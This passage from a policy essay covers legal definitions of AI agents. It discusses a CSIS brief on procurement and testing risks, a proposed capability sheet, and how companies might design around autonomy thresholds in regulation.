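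CSIS warns of three consequences, mainly for defense:

- *Testing.* If a short script and an autonomous planning system are both "agents", no standard test can suit both.
- *Procurement.* A government that asks for "agentic capabilities" may get a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than it realized. Sellers can call basic automation an agent to charge more, or call a powerful system an assistant to avoid scrutiny.
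- *Governance.* Officials may not know which safety and legal reviews apply, and may test a system's narrow performance while missing how it changes who makes decisions.

The brief's examples are mostly hypothetical, so they show how vague terms could lead to bad purchases but not how often this has happened. Still, the reasoning is plausible, and the proposed remedy would help even if the problem is rare. Sellers would have to fill in a capability sheet stating, among other things, where a system fits into an organization's work, what it can start on its own, what needs human approval and who is responsible for its actions. The most autonomous systems would then face the hardest tests.

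CSIS favors a *relational* view, in which agency arises from how people, institutions and technology work together, but one can accept the capability sheet without that theory. Defining an agent by its conduct over time leads a buyer to ask whether the system can start work that nobody requested and whether it acts on notes from earlier runs. The buyer will learn more from these questions than from asking whether the system is "agentic".

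### Broad definitions, narrow ones and ways around them

Legislators who want to define agents have to decide how broad the definition should be. Blycha and colleagues use a broad one that doesn't require initiative, persistence or a controller, so it would leave out few dangerous systems. However, it covers a program that files receipts as well as one that trades shares, and a duty that suits the trading program may be far too heavy for the receipt program.

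A narrower definition, like the four-clause one, makes heavier duties more reasonable but gives companies a reason to stay just outside it. A developer could replace the heartbeat with a button marked "Start today's checks", so that everything the assistant did that day would arguably answer a request. Another developer could sell the assistant without a timer and let users schedule it with separate software. If the law tested for stored memory, a third could delete the agent's notes after every run and let it work out its unfinished tasks from its sent mail.

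The EU already has some experience with thresholds. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider of that model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Nannini and colleagues note that critics find this threshold both too broad and too narrow. A company that wanted to avoid a provider's duties could keep its training compute just below a third.

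Grading autonomy would avoid an all-or-nothing threshold. A policy brief by the think tank interface proposes levels of autonomy for AI agents to guide courts and insurers. The analogy is with vehicle law, which moves responsibility from drivers to manufacturers as cars become more autonomous. Grades allow duties to increase gradually, but every boundary between grades is also a threshold. If a higher grade moved liability from users to developers, developers would have a reason to keep a pointless approval step to get a lower grade.

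Basing duties on uses, as the EU does, also leaves a loophole. A seller's terms of service can forbid using the product for recruitment even when the seller knows that many customers will do so anyway. It therefore matters that companies block excluded uses in the software as well as forbidding them in the contract.

Avoiding a rule does no harm if it achieves what the rule was meant to achieve. Suppose a law required any agent that acts unprompted to shut down unless someone confirmed every 90 days that they still wanted it. A company could avoid this law by requiring its users to press a button every morning. The mailbox assistant would then have stopped the day after its user died, which is the sort of result the law was meant to produce. Initiative is a good threshold for rules about unattended software, but it would be a bad one for a law requiring security tests, because the same button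 would exempt the assistant from testing without making it any less likely to send its user's tax records to a stranger. A better threshold for that law would be what the assistant can read and whom it can write to.
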